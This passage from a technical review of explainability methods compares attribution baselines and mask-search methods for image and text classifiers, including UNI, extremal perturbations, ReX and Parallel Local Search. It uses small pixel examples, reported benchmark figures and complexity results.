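4. Use the altered photograph as the baseline for integrated gradients in the original network.

If θ stands for the original weights and θ' for the changed ones, step 3 looks for a change δ to the photograph that minimises

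D( F(x; θ'), F(x + δ; θ) )

where F gives the probabilities of all the classes and D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. In the main experiments, the search took ten steps and fixed the length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at 0.25.

Choi and colleagues object that fixed baselines impose assumptions that may not hold for the network. In their examples, a black baseline missed a boat's dark hull, a blurred baseline worked badly on blurred photographs, and a noise baseline gave erratic maps for noisy ones. They want a baseline that is close to the photograph, and they want the output for the predicted class to rise steadily from one to the other. The table compares UNI with integrated gradients from a black image on these points. Path correlation is 1 if confidence rises at every step from the baseline to the photograph.

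| Network | Path correlation, black image | Path correlation, UNI | Insertion, black image | Insertion, UNI | Fall in confidence at the UNI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 82% |
| EfficientNet-v2-s | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 77% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 95% |
| VGG-16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 70% |
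| Swin-T | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 85% |

UNI also beat the other five methods on insertion for all six networks, in tests on 10,000 photographs. Choi and colleagues separately removed random sets of a quarter of the pixels and compared the change in output with the total attribution of those pixels. UNI had the best or joint-best correlation for five of the six networks, but its correlations were only 0.06 to 0.18.

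The insertion results are stronger evidence than the high path correlations because the search for the baseline doesn't optimise them directly. UNI finds its baseline by moving the input a short distance to match predictions with lower confidence in the class, so confidence is almost bound to rise steadily on the path back to the input.

### Changes nobody can see

The UNI baseline greatly lowers the network's confidence but hardly changes the photograph. Choi and colleagues report average distances of 0.014 to 0.025 on a learned measure of visual difference, where 0 means that two images are identical. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a change of length 0.25 spread over them is typically about 0.0006 per value. With values from 0 to 1, that is about a sixth of the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

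Such a baseline strongly resembles an adversarial example, an image with tiny calculated changes that make a network misclassify it. Sundararajan and colleagues warned about this kind of baseline, using a photograph of a microscope, because the map may show artefacts of the changes. To a person, a UNI baseline for a goldfinch still looks like a goldfinch. The changes remove the network's confidence, but not necessarily the beak or the yellow plumage.

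The same thing happened with text. Choi and colleagues tried UNI on three language models and measured how closely its attributions matched the effects of replacing internal activations. On Pythia-1B, the average distance from those effects was 3.12, compared with 6.64 for a random baseline. But when they converted each baseline back into its nearest words, they got the original prompt, so the baseline had changed the numbers that represent the words without removing any.

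Martino and Tschiatschek also ran into the problem. Without smoothing, the predictions for their example photograph became much more even while the image still looked nearly the same. They cite adversarial examples as a reason for adding smoothing. Fixing the strengths of the waves, as Picard and colleagues do, also rules out some of these changes. Both remedies limit the search to changes that make sense to people, so they bring back some of the human judgement that computed baselines were meant to avoid.

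Supporters of UNI can reply that it is meant to explain the network, and that networks may use patterns too faint for people to see. A map that ignored these patterns would then be wrong, however sensible it looked. This is a fair reply for someone studying the network's weaknesses, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know whether the network relied on a tumour, since the baseline contains the same tumour.

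Choi and colleagues tested the maps' stability by altering photographs slightly to change the maps as much as possible without changing the predicted class. The rank correlation between the maps before and after was about 0.27 to 0.32 for UNI, and at most 0.14 for integrated gradients. UNI was clearly more stable, but a correlation of 0.3 still means that most of the ranking changed. The results for two of the six networks are identical to the last digit for every method, which suggests a copying error.

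### The nearest undecided input

With two classes, a neutral input should have an output of ½. Such inputs lie on the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Izzo and colleagues used boundary points as baselines for very simple networks. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) later set three conditions for the best baseline: it lies on the boundary, it lies within the data distribution, and no other boundary point is closer to the input being explained.

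To find candidate baselines, the algorithm starts from an example and checks which class the network predicts. It then picks a random example of the other class and moves towards it by a fraction of the distance equal to the gap between the current output and ½, so an output of 0.9 moves it 40% of the way. The algorithm repeats this, changing direction whenever the predicted class changes, until the output is close enough to ½. After many runs, the user picks the candidate nearest to the input being explained.

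The nearest point matters because a straight path from a more distant one may cross the boundary again before reaching the input. Integrated gradients would then collect gradients from several parts of the boundary. In one example, the nearest baseline gave only positive scores, while a distant one gave both positive and negative scores.

Morasso and colleagues tested the search on four artificial datasets, each with two classes. On the two datasets with two features, it found the same boundary as a method that calculates it exactly. The other two were a dataset with three features and a set of 2,500 simulated brain images, each with 5,290 features, of which only 53 were informative. For both, the candidates appeared between the classes in a two-dimensional projection. These tests show that the algorithm can find the boundary, but they are much weaker evidence that the attributions are right.

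Positive scores are not evidence that the attributions are right either, because they can follow from the geometry. Take a linear model with weight wᵢ for feature i. The shortest way to its boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so xᵢ − x'ᵢ = t·wᵢ for some number t. The integrated gradients score is

wᵢ × (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) = t·wᵢ²

which is positive for every feature with a nonzero weight when the explained output is above ½. The relative sizes of the scores also depend only on the weights. Every input gets the same ranking of features, whatever its own values are. A baseline chosen for each input separately can therefore produce an explanation that says nothing specific about that input.

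The two-pixel example shows another difficulty. Suppose we let the pixels take any value between 0 and 1, keep the same formulas for the four models, and look for the point nearest to (1,1) where the output is ½.

| Model | Nearest point with output ½ | Shapley values (φ₁, φ₂) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (½, 1) | (½, 0) |
| x₂ | (1, ½) | (0, ½) |
| x₁·x₂ | (0.71, 0.71) | (¼, ¼) |
| max(x₁, x₂) | (½, ½) | (¼, ¼) |

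The scores are the same as with marginal replacement from the dataset, although each model now has a different baseline. None of these baselines occurs in the data, which contains only (0,0) and (1,1), so the three conditions can't all hold. The same problem is likely wherever the classes are well separated. With photographs, the algorithm would blend a picture of a cat towards one of a dog, and the image where the classifier's scores are tied could easily look like a double exposure.

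### The constant that does least harm

All these methods choose a baseline by the network's output on complete inputs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, instead choose a replacement by how well the model performs with it across a dataset. They developed the idea for the internal parts of models, but it applies equally well to pixels. For a component that normally varies from input to input, the replacement is the constant

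a* = argmin over a of E L( f(x with the component set to a), y )

where y is the correct answer, L is the loss, and E averages over the dataset. The increase in loss under this constant measures how important the component is.

Li and Janson choose the constant with the lowest loss because a replacement can do harm in two ways. It removes information, as intended, but it can also mislead the rest of the model, so a badly chosen constant makes a component look important. With the lowest-loss constant, they try to leave only the harm that comes from losing information.

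By definition, this loss can't be higher than the loss from setting the component to zero or to its mean. It also can't be higher than the loss from drawing the component's value at random from other inputs, because that loss is an average over many constants and an average can't be lower than the minimum.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the correct answer is 0 for the black image and 1 for the white one, and the loss is the squared error. For the model x₁·x₂, replacing the first pixel with black gives an average loss of ½, drawing it from the data gives ¼, and using its mean gives ⅛. Replacing it with white gives 0, because the product becomes x₂, which is always correct. For max(x₁, x₂), the best constant is black, which also reduces the model to x₂. For the model x₁, the best constant is mid-grey, with a loss of ¼. The best replacement therefore depends on the model, even when the models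 agree on all the data. It also depends on which pixels are missing. If both are missing from the product model, the best output is ½, but replacing both with white gives 1.

For the product, the first pixel has no importance, and neither does the second when it is removed alone. This is correct if the question is whether the model can do without a pixel, but the model's formula still uses both. The same issue arises in Redwood's three-module example, where the best constant for module M2 is zero. Zero triggers the switch to the backup module, which makes M2 look unimportant.

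The method also needs the correct answers and a separate search for each component or set of components. Because it measures importance over a whole dataset, it doesn't by itself explain the model's output on a single photograph.

### Fitting the baseline to a test

Another option is to choose the baseline whose map scores best on a test. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2025) do this in *BEE* (baseline exploration-exploitation). They draw baselines from a mixture of distributions and learn which ones work best on a test the user chooses. The method makes many maps of the same photograph and keeps the one with the highest score.

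Choosing a map by its score on a test is reasonable if the test measures exactly what the user needs. But because the map was chosen for that score, a high score is little evidence that the map is right in any other sense. If the test fills deleted pixels with blur, for instance, the method can favour baselines that happen to suit blurred images. Supporters can answer by reporting results on tests they did not use to choose the map.

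The same concern applies, less strongly, to methods with many adjustable settings. Martino and Tschiatschek chose FRInGe's settings partly by its insertion and deletion results on a subset of the photographs used in the final comparison. They acknowledge that this doesn't show how well the settings work on new images. FRInGe did best on magnitude-aligned insertion, which they did not use for tuning, so that result is more convincing.

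### Training a network to know what is missing

Developers can train a network to treat certain inputs as empty, instead of searching for such an input after training. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) did this for a network that classifies molecules, in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*. They trained it on baseline molecules alongside the real examples, labelling some of the baselines 1 and others 0.

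The contradictory labels are deliberate. If both labels are equally common and the network gives the baseline a probability p of belonging to class 1, its average loss on the baseline examples is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = ½. The network therefore learns to be undecided about the baseline, and nobody has to hope that a blank input happens to be neutral. However, this fixes the output only for the complete baseline. A molecule with half its features missing is still unlike anything in training.

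Training the network on partly masked inputs with the correct labels deals with that gap, because it pushes the network towards sensible outputs on such inputs. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) propose this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, which also develops ways to search for important features. As Picard and colleagues summarise Hase et al.'s concern, the output on an unfamiliar input depends partly on the random weights with which training began, and users don't expect an explanation to depend on those weights.

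The mask has to be distinguishable from real values, as the two-pixel example shows. Suppose we train a network on the two images and black out each pixel half the time. A (0,0) input could then be the real black image or the white image with both pixels masked. Four out of five such inputs are the black image, so the best output is 0.2 instead of 0. The network is less accurate on the real black image because black can also mean "missing". Using a separate symbol for "missing" avoids this.

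Some architectures make it easier to represent missing input. A vision transformer divides a photograph into patches and processes them as a list, so a user can drop a patch instead of painting over it. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) study this option in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. Picard and colleagues consider the problem only slightly better posed for these networks. Dropping patches avoids misleading grey shapes, but a shorter list may still be unfamiliar to a network trained only on complete ones.

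Masked diffusion language models produce text by filling in masked words. Their training covers texts with few, many or all of the words masked, so the learned mask symbol is a natural baseline. Researchers can use partly masked texts to explain such a model without retraining it.

Masked training brings back a problem from the previous section, though. If a network learns perfectly from masked inputs, its output for a set of kept features is the average correct answer given those features. In the two-pixel example with a separate symbol for "missing", the output is 1 if either white pixel remains and ½ if both are missing. The Shapley values are then (¼, ¼), as with conditional replacement, whichever of the four models we started from. The explanation is accurate for the new network, but it can't reveal that the original model used only one pixel.

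The main objection to retraining is that it produces a different network from the one the user asked about. Similar predictions don't make the two networks equivalent, as Frye and colleagues showed with two census networks. Retraining may also remove the fault an auditor is looking for.

A developer who has not yet released a network can include masking in its training from the start, so that the explanations and predictions come from the same model. Whether this is worth any loss of accuracy depends on how much the explanations matter. An auditor who must explain a network already in use could instead train a second network to predict the original's output from the kept features, as Frye and colleagues did. This leaves the original unchanged but gives conditional values, so the objections to those values also apply.

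## Searching for the partition that explains one input

The partition still has to be chosen after the network and baseline are fixed. Shapley values average over every partition, whereas a search returns one, which anyone can check by running the network on a single hybrid input. If the network still outputs "goldfinch" when shown only 5% of a photograph on a blank background, that 5% is a sufficient set.

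The whole photograph is always sufficient, so the search has to look for a small set. It can look for the smallest kept set S that preserves the output, or for the smallest replaced set R that destroys it:

keep: minimise |S| subject to f(h(x, x', S)) ≥ t

delete: minimise |R| subject to f(h(x, x', N \ R)) < t

Here N \ R contains all the pixels outside R, and t is the lowest output that still counts as preserved.

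### Why keeping and deleting disagree

For the two-pixel image (1,1) with a black baseline and t = 1, preserving the output of the product x₁·x₂ requires keeping both pixels white, but blacking out either one destroys it. For the maximum, keeping either pixel white preserves the output, and destroying it requires blacking out both.

| Model | Smallest kept set that preserves the output | Smallest replaced set that destroys it |
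|---|---|---|
| x₁ | {1} | {1} |
| x₂ | {2} | {2} |
| x₁·x₂ | {1, 2} | {1} or {2} |
| max(x₁, x₂) | {1} or {2} | {1, 2} |

With this baseline, the Shapley values were (½, ½) for both the product and the maximum. The two searches together distinguish these models, but either search alone can mislead. A deletion search on the product returns a single pixel, and a reader could easily conclude that the other doesn't matter.

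A classifier can behave like the maximum on a photograph. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, found four separate sufficient sets in a photograph of a starfish. If restoring a pixel never lowers the output, a deletion can change the class only if it removes at least one pixel from each set, because any set left intact would preserve the class. In their deletion test, the area under the curve, as a share of the original confidence, was 0.32 for the starfish and 0.1 for a photograph of a bison with only one important region.

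*Ablation Path Saliency* reports that the features kept longest in a keep search are often not the ones removed first in a deletion search. Sometimes almost any feature is enough to preserve the class, and sometimes removing almost any feature changes it. In both cases there is little basis for choosing one feature over another.

One remedy is to combine the two aims and maximise f(h(x, x', S)) − f(h(x, x', N \ S)), so that the kept pixels preserve the output and the rest do not. For both the product and the maximum, this difference is 1 if S holds both pixels and 0 if it holds one. The combined search therefore gives a single answer for each model, which is both pixels, but it no longer shows whether the model needs both or either one is enough.

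### Learning a mask

An image cut into just 64 patches has about 75 million sets of six patches, and with individual pixels the number of possible sets is astronomically larger. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), avoided trying them one by one. They gave each pixel a mask value between 0 (fully replaced) and 1 (fully kept), then used gradients to adjust all the values at once. In the version that keeps pixels, the search maximises

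f(m ⊗ x) − λ‖m‖₁ − β·TV(m)

where m ⊗ x is the photograph with the mask m applied. The sum of the mask values, ‖m‖₁, penalises large masks. TV(m) grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values, so it penalises ragged ones. The numbers λ and β set the strength of the two penalties.

The two-pixel models show how much the explanation depends on λ. Without the smoothness penalty, and with a mask that fades each pixel towards black, the objective for the product is m₁m₂ − λ(m₁ + m₂). This is 1 − 2λ for keeping both pixels and 0 for keeping neither, so the best mask keeps both if λ is below ½ and neither if it is above. The maximum still outputs 1 with only one pixel kept, so its best mask keeps one for any λ below 1. At λ = 0.7, the explanation is empty for the product but contains one pixel for the maximum, although both models output 1 on the original input.

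Gradients can also lead the search to the wrong answer. At λ = 0.3, the best mask keeps both pixels of the product. But if both mask values start at 0.2, raising either one increases the output at a rate of 0.2 and the penalty at a rate of 0.3, so the search shrinks both values to zero.

### Fixing the area

The trade-off between the output and the two penalties has no clear meaning, as Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), point out, because the three terms measure different things. Masks made with different penalties are also hard to compare. Their alternative fixes the area of the mask and maximises only the output:

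1. Choose an area a, such as 5% of the photograph, and start with a mask that keeps everything.
2. Use gradients to raise the class score, with a heavy penalty for any departure from the chosen area. To compute the penalty, sort the mask values and compare them with a list in which a share a are ones and the rest are zeros. This also pushes the values towards 0 or 1.
3. Build the mask from smooth spots, so that it cannot form very fine patterns. Where spots overlap, each pixel takes the highest value instead of the average, which keeps the middle of a preserved region close to 1.
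4. Repeat for other areas and report the smallest one whose score reaches t.

If m_a is the best smooth mask of area a, the reported area is

a* = min { a : f(m_a ⊗ x) ≥ t }

They call the resulting mask an extremal perturbation. In the main experiments they blurred the replaced pixels, tried six mask areas from 5% to 80% of the image, and set t to the class score of the original image.

For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it. Blurring the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. For 98.45% of the images in the ImageNet validation set, the score rose steadily with area up to a*.

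They also used the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a map falls on the object that people marked. On the VOC07 photographs, extremal perturbations scored 88.7% for the network VGG16 and 86.3% for ResNet50. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from gradients in a late layer, scored 86.6% and 90.4%. The pointing game tests agreement with people, but *Ablation Path Saliency* notes that the misses may be the most informative cases, because they can reveal a network that relies on the background.

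Fong and colleagues argue that one extremal mask describes a family of smaller masks, since none of those reaches t. This argument holds for the exact optimum, but a gradient search may not find it, and a smaller mask that is less smooth might also reach t. The method also has more settings than its description suggests. *Ablation Path Saliency* counts at least five fixed constants in the examples.

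### Every area at once

Another way to avoid choosing an area is to score masks of many sizes together. Singh and Namboodiri, in *Saliency as a Schedule* (2024), give each pixel a priority, smooth the priorities across the image and turn them into 20 masks, from one that keeps 5% of the photograph to one that keeps all of it. A pixel with smoothed priority p gets the value

m_k = σ(p − c_k)

in mask k, where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. They solve for the threshold c_k that gives the mask the right area. Lowering the threshold can only raise mask values, so each larger mask contains the smaller ones.

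The search adjusts the priorities to maximise the sum of the class scores over all 20 masks, minus the sum over the 20 reversed masks. An important pixel raises this total most when it has a high priority, because it then appears in more of the masks. The search needs no penalty on mask size, because the total already includes a mask of each size.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the method scored 0.677 on insertion and 0.151 on deletion for a VGG16 network, compared with 0.574 and 0.183 for the best of the four competing methods. Over three datasets and two networks, it did best in 15 of 18 comparisons. But the search optimises nearly the same quantities that these tests measure, though with a different fill. The images were at most 32 × 32 pixels. Singh and Namboodiri compared their method with other mask searches only on example pictures.

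*Ablation Path Saliency* had already used a continuous version of this idea. As s runs from 0 to 1, a mask φ(s) gradually replaces the photograph with the baseline. No pixel may turn back, and the replaced area must grow at a constant rate. The search maximises the average output along the way,

∫₀¹ f( x + φ(s)(x' − x) ) ds

Suppose the output is 1 up to some point s* and 0 after it. The average is s*, which is also the share of the image that has been replaced at that point. Maximising the average means replacing as much of the image as possible while preserving the class, which is the keep search again. Integrated gradients follows the simplest path of this kind, in which all pixels fade at the same rate.

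### Random replacements

The masks so far only have to work with one baseline. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), draw the replaced values at random instead. The distortion of a kept set is the average squared change in the output,

D(S) = E ( f(x) − f(h(x, x', S)) )²

up to a constant factor, and the rate is the number of kept features. The search looks for the lowest rate whose distortion stays within a tolerance ε. The names come from data compression, where the same trade-off sets the size of a file against the damage to its content. D(S) is also the average unexplained effect from path patching, with a squared difference and a single explained input.

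In the two-pixel example, suppose each replaced pixel is black or white with equal probability, independently of the other. Then D(S) is the probability that the output becomes 0.

| Model | Keep nothing | Keep pixel 1 | Keep both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁·x₂ | ¾ | ½ | 0 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | ¼ | 0 | 0 |

With a tolerance of ¼, the smallest set has two pixels for the product, one for x₁ and none for the maximum. The maximum needs none because random fills usually contain a white pixel. For real networks, Macdonald and colleagues use a mask with values between 0 and 1 and penalize its size, so they also have to choose how strong the penalty is. They approximate the distribution of values at each layer as normal, which avoids running the network on many random fills.

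### How hard the exact problem is

With one fixed baseline, a single run of the network shows whether a set is sufficient. Showing that no smaller part of it is sufficient is much harder, because a set of 30 patches has about a billion subsets. Removing each patch alone would be enough if restoring pixels never lowered the output, but it can, as in the porcupine example. Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set has no smaller sufficient part is co-NP-complete. No method can do this efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

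A set with no removable part may still not be the smallest. For example, if the model is max(x₁, x₂·x₃), all three pixels are white and the baseline is black, the set {2, 3} stops working if it loses either pixel, but {1} also works and is smaller.

Random fills make it hard even to check whether a set of features is sufficient. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues studied this in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021), for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs and output. They call a set of features δ-relevant if fixing those features and randomising the rest preserves the output with probability at least δ. Deciding whether such a set exists with at most k features is complete for the class NP^PP. Roughly, one has to guess the right set and then solve a hard counting problem to check it, because the probability depends on every possible fill.

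Sampling can replace the exact count if each set's probability is either at least δ or clearly below it. Even then, they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a set whose size is within a factor of n^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above 0, unless P = NP. With n = 10,000 features and α = ½, that factor is 100.

These results concern the worst case over all possible classifiers, and the problem may be much easier for a trained network and an ordinary photograph. But a heuristic search doesn't guarantee the smallest set. If it finds 3% of a photograph that preserves the class, then 3% is enough for this network and baseline, but 1% might also be enough.

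### Search without a soft mask

Hase and colleagues, who proposed training networks on masked inputs, tested several searches that keep or remove whole tokens (words or parts of words). They measured the fall in the model's confidence when only the chosen tokens remain and, separately, when the chosen tokens are missing. In both cases they averaged over choices of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. Their best method, Parallel Local Search, works as follows:

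1. Start with a random set of tokens of the required size and measure the result.
2. Propose a similar set that this run has not yet tried.
3. Move to the new set if it does better.
4. Make ten such runs in parallel and keep the best set.

Every method had the same limit, typically 1,000 passes through the model. The table shows the average falls, in percentage points, on BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple linear model to the outputs for partly masked inputs.

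| Method | Fall when only the chosen tokens remain (lower is better) | Fall when the chosen tokens are missing (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 20.78 | 16.80 |
| LIME | 2.15 | 52.02 |
| Gradient-guided search | 5.12 | 30.04 |
| Random search | −0.58 | 55.78 |
| Parallel Local Search | −1.17 | 72.78 |

A negative number means the model was more confident with the chosen tokens alone than with the whole text. Random search beat LIME on the first measure in nine of ten comparisons across datasets and models. The searches have an advantage because they can choose a different set for each column, whereas LIME and integrated gradients use one ranking for both. Still, a new search method should at least beat random search with the same number of passes, and only Parallel Local Search did so consistently.

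### Refining regions by responsibility

For photographs, Chockler and colleagues developed ReX, a search that needs only the class a network predicts, not its gradients or probabilities, so it can be used with a proprietary model. They define an explanation as a sufficient set of pixels that contains no smaller sufficient set. A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation does. With a black baseline, the two pixels have responsibilities of ½ each when the model outputs their product, 1 each when it outputs their maximum, and 1 and 0 when it outputs x₁.

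Exact responsibilities are as hard to compute as the smallest sets, so ReX approximates them:

1. Cut the photograph at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the network on every combination of them, with the others masked, and note which combinations keep the class.
3. Give each rectangle a responsibility. If two rectangles preserve the class only together, each gets ½.
4. Cut the responsible rectangles into four again and repeat. If a combination needs two rectangles, leave one intact while refining the other, then swap them.
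5. Stop when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four pieces are equally responsible.
6. Average the results over 20 random starting cuts, then restore pixels from the most to the least responsible until the class returns.

By default, ReX refines only the smallest combination that preserves the class, which saves time but can miss others. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of pixels. The search assumes that important pixels lie within important rectangles. Chockler and colleagues say this assumption can fail in principle, especially for adversarial images, but that they did not see it fail in practice.

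They compared ReX with other methods by restoring pixels in each method's order of importance until the network gave the original class. The table shows the average share of each ImageNet photograph that had to be restored. RISE, like ReX, needs no gradients. It scores pixels by the network's output on thousands of randomly masked copies of the photograph.

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
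| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |

ReX took about 6 seconds per photograph, including the final step, and Grad-CAM took about 4. Comparing the methods on how small a sufficient set they find favours ReX, because none of the others is designed to find one. Integrated gradients, for example, often ranks scattered pixels highly. Agreement with human outlines was more mixed. For ResNet50, 64% of the ReX explanation lay inside the outlined object on one dataset, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM, but on another dataset the figures were 62% for ReX and 67% for Grad-CAM.

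### Pixels, regions and interacting groups

A search over regions has fewer sets to try than a search over pixels, but it can only return whole regions. LIME usually takes its regions from a separate program that divides the picture by colour and texture. If a region covers both a bird's head and part of a branch, LIME can't separate them. Chockler and colleagues cite a study of brain scans in which such regions had no medical meaning and LIME did badly. ReX draws its own rectangles and averages over many random divisions, so no single one matters much.

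Kapishnikov and colleagues keep the colour-based regions but divide the photograph six times, from coarse to fine, so that the regions overlap. Their method, XRAI, computes integrated gradients with black and white baselines, then repeatedly adds the region with the highest total attribution per pixel. They justify summing the scores with their test on two-pixel images and random surfaces, where one pixel's score could be zero but the two scores always summed to about 1.

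To compare methods, they started with a blurred photograph, sharpened the regions each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the network's confidence recovered. On Inception, XRAI scored 0.720, compared with 0.703 for Grad-CAM and 0.601 for integrated gradients with the same two baselines. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than XRAI, 0.760 to 0.749. XRAI chooses and ranks regions without running the network on them, so it doesn't test whether they are sufficient.

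The masked units can also be channels, the separate feature maps inside a network, instead of parts of the picture. For a photograph of a Leonberger dog, Fong and colleagues found that keeping 25 of the 528 channels in one layer was enough to reach the original class score. A list of channels means little to a person, so they also generated images to show what the chosen channels respond to.

Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024), let the model's behaviour on one input determine the units. They look for a grouping in which features that interact belong together, so that the effects of the groups can simply be added up. For two pixels, the interaction is

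v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

With a black baseline, the interaction between the two pixels is 0 for the model x₁, so the pixels can stay separate. It is 1 for the product and −1 for the maximum, so the two pixels form one group in those models.

Their criterion balances how well the groups account for the model against how complicated the grouping is. Ten features can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so the method uses a statistical test to rule out combinations of features that show no significant interaction. Unlike a sufficient set, the grouping shows which pixels to consider together. It doesn't distinguish the product from the maximum, because both get the same group with the same total effect of 1.

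### Masks that preserve the output for the wrong reason

A mask can add edges and patterns to a picture as well as remove content. Fong and Vedaldi found that an unrestricted search usually produces masks that work like adversarial examples. *Ablation Path Saliency* points out that such masks are poor explanations because the network may classify the masked picture through quite different internal activity, so the mask may not show what led to the original prediction. Mask values between 0 and 1 also blend two images into a double exposure, as expected gradients does.

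Smoothing the mask helps, but nobody can tell in advance how much smoothing it needs. In one experiment in *Ablation Path Saliency*, a weak filter left many masks with suspiciously high scores. Such masks disappeared when the filter reached 5 pixels, and pointing game results were best at 7 pixels.

A wide filter can't pick out a small feature, and it can also move the mask. In a photograph of a dog, strong smoothing pushed the mask into a corner, where less of its edge lay inside the picture. The mask still covered enough of the head to preserve the class, but its highest point was misleadingly in front of the nose. In a test on 100 photographs with one version of the method, suppressing the edges of the map raised the pointing score from 52.4% to 76.4%, compared with 71.4% for always pointing to the centre.

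Experiments on text models indicate how much a search can gain from unfamiliar inputs. Parallel Local Search lowered the BoolQ model's confidence by 72.78 points, but by only 47.80 when Hase and colleagues also trained the model on masked texts. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only the chosen tokens raised confidence by 1.65 points without this extra training and lowered it by 14.16 points with it. They conclude that it is easier to find sets of tokens that push a model's confidence to an extreme when the masked texts are unlike its training data. The retrained model may also rely on different words, so unfamiliar inputs may not explain all of these differences.

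The outline of a mask can also convey the class. If a photograph shows a goldfinch against a bright, empty sky and the baseline is black, an unconstrained search could keep a bird-shaped piece of sky, producing a white silhouette. None of the kept pixels belongs to the goldfinch, yet the network might still recognise one. Smoothing the mask prevents fine detail, but a recognisable silhouette can be quite coarse. A blurred baseline would help in this case, because empty sky looks almost the same when blurred, so the mask would leave no visible edge. To test for this effect, one can also fill the kept area with a flat colour and run the network again. If it still predicts the class, the shape accounts for much of the prediction.

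Searches that start with large regions and use no gradients have fewer opportunities to find such patterns. *Ablation Path Saliency* says that an earlier causal method, which masks ever finer regions as ReX does, seems largely to avoid adversarial masks, though it calls the method's random approximations mathematically unclear. Random fills also help, because a pattern that depends on one background will often fail on others. But a set that must work with every possible fill may be much larger. Chockler and colleagues considered this stricter requirement and rejected it because it gives less intuitive results for images.

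### Several answers, and a different one for each baseline

For the maximum, {1} and {2} are equally good answers, and which one the search returns depends only on its details. Chockler and colleagues found a similar case in a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it. The area around the rear tyre was enough to preserve the class, and so was a separate set made up of the front tyre and a small piece of the rear one. A developer who saw only the first set might expect the network to fail if something hid the rear tyre completely. The map of responsibilities shows both areas, and one can search it for further sets, but a single set does not indicate that others exist.

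Even a perfect search can return a different partition if the baseline changes. In the earlier example of the two-pixel image, suppose the output counts as preserved if it is at least ½.

| Model | Black baseline | Mid-grey baseline | White baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | {1} | Empty set | Empty set |
| x₁·x₂ | {1, 2} | {1} or {2} | Empty set |
| max(x₁, x₂) | {1} or {2} | Empty set | Empty set |

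Chang and colleagues' comparison of six fills showed the same thing for photographs. The route to the baseline can also matter. *Ablation Path Saliency* compared two ways of turning a photograph into its blurred copy, fading between the two images and blurring the original step by step. With nearly the same smoothing, fading scored 48.3% in the pointing game on 100 photographs from the COCO dataset, and gradual blurring scored 39.5%.

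ReX's definition of an explanation also depends on the baseline. If the network already assigns the class in question to the fully masked image, the only explanation is the empty set. This is logically correct, since the network needs nothing from the photograph to produce that class, but the user learns only that the baseline was unsuitable.

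## One partition per input or one for the whole dataset

A search on one photograph of a goldfinch may return a small patch around the bird, and a search on the next may return a patch somewhere else. A patch that preserves the class of the first photograph can't be used to predict anything about the second. Using one partition for every input in a dataset usually requires a larger kept set, because it must work for all the inputs, but the result is a claim about the model that anyone can check on new inputs.

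### A three-pixel example

Suppose an image has three pixels, each independently black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The model outputs x₁ if x₃ = 1 and x₂ if x₃ = 0, so pixel 3 works as a switch. Because the pixels are independent, every hybrid input is an ordinary member of the dataset, and marginal and conditional replacement are the same. The example therefore isolates the choice of partition from the disputes about the baseline.

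The output for the input (1,0,1) is 1. If we keep pixels 1 and 3, the output stays at 1 whatever replaces pixel 2. No smaller set of pixels guarantees this. If we keep only pixel 1 and draw the others from the dataset, the output stays at 1 three-quarters of the time.

Every input has a two-pixel set that fixes its output, {1, 3} if pixel 3 is white and {2, 3} if it is black, but no single two-pixel set works for all inputs. If we always keep pixels 1 and 3, the output is correct whenever pixel 3 is white. Pixel 3 is black half the time, and the model then outputs the randomly drawn pixel 2, which is wrong half the time, so the error is ½ × ½ = ¼. Keeping pixels 1 and 2 also gives an error of ¼, because the redrawn pixel 3 selects the wrong pixel half the time, and the two pixels differ in half of those cases.

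| Kept set, the same for every input | Share of outputs that change |
|---|---|
| None, or only pixel 3 | ½ |
| Only pixel 1, or only pixel 2 | ⅜ |
| Any two pixels | ¼ |
| All three pixels | 0 |

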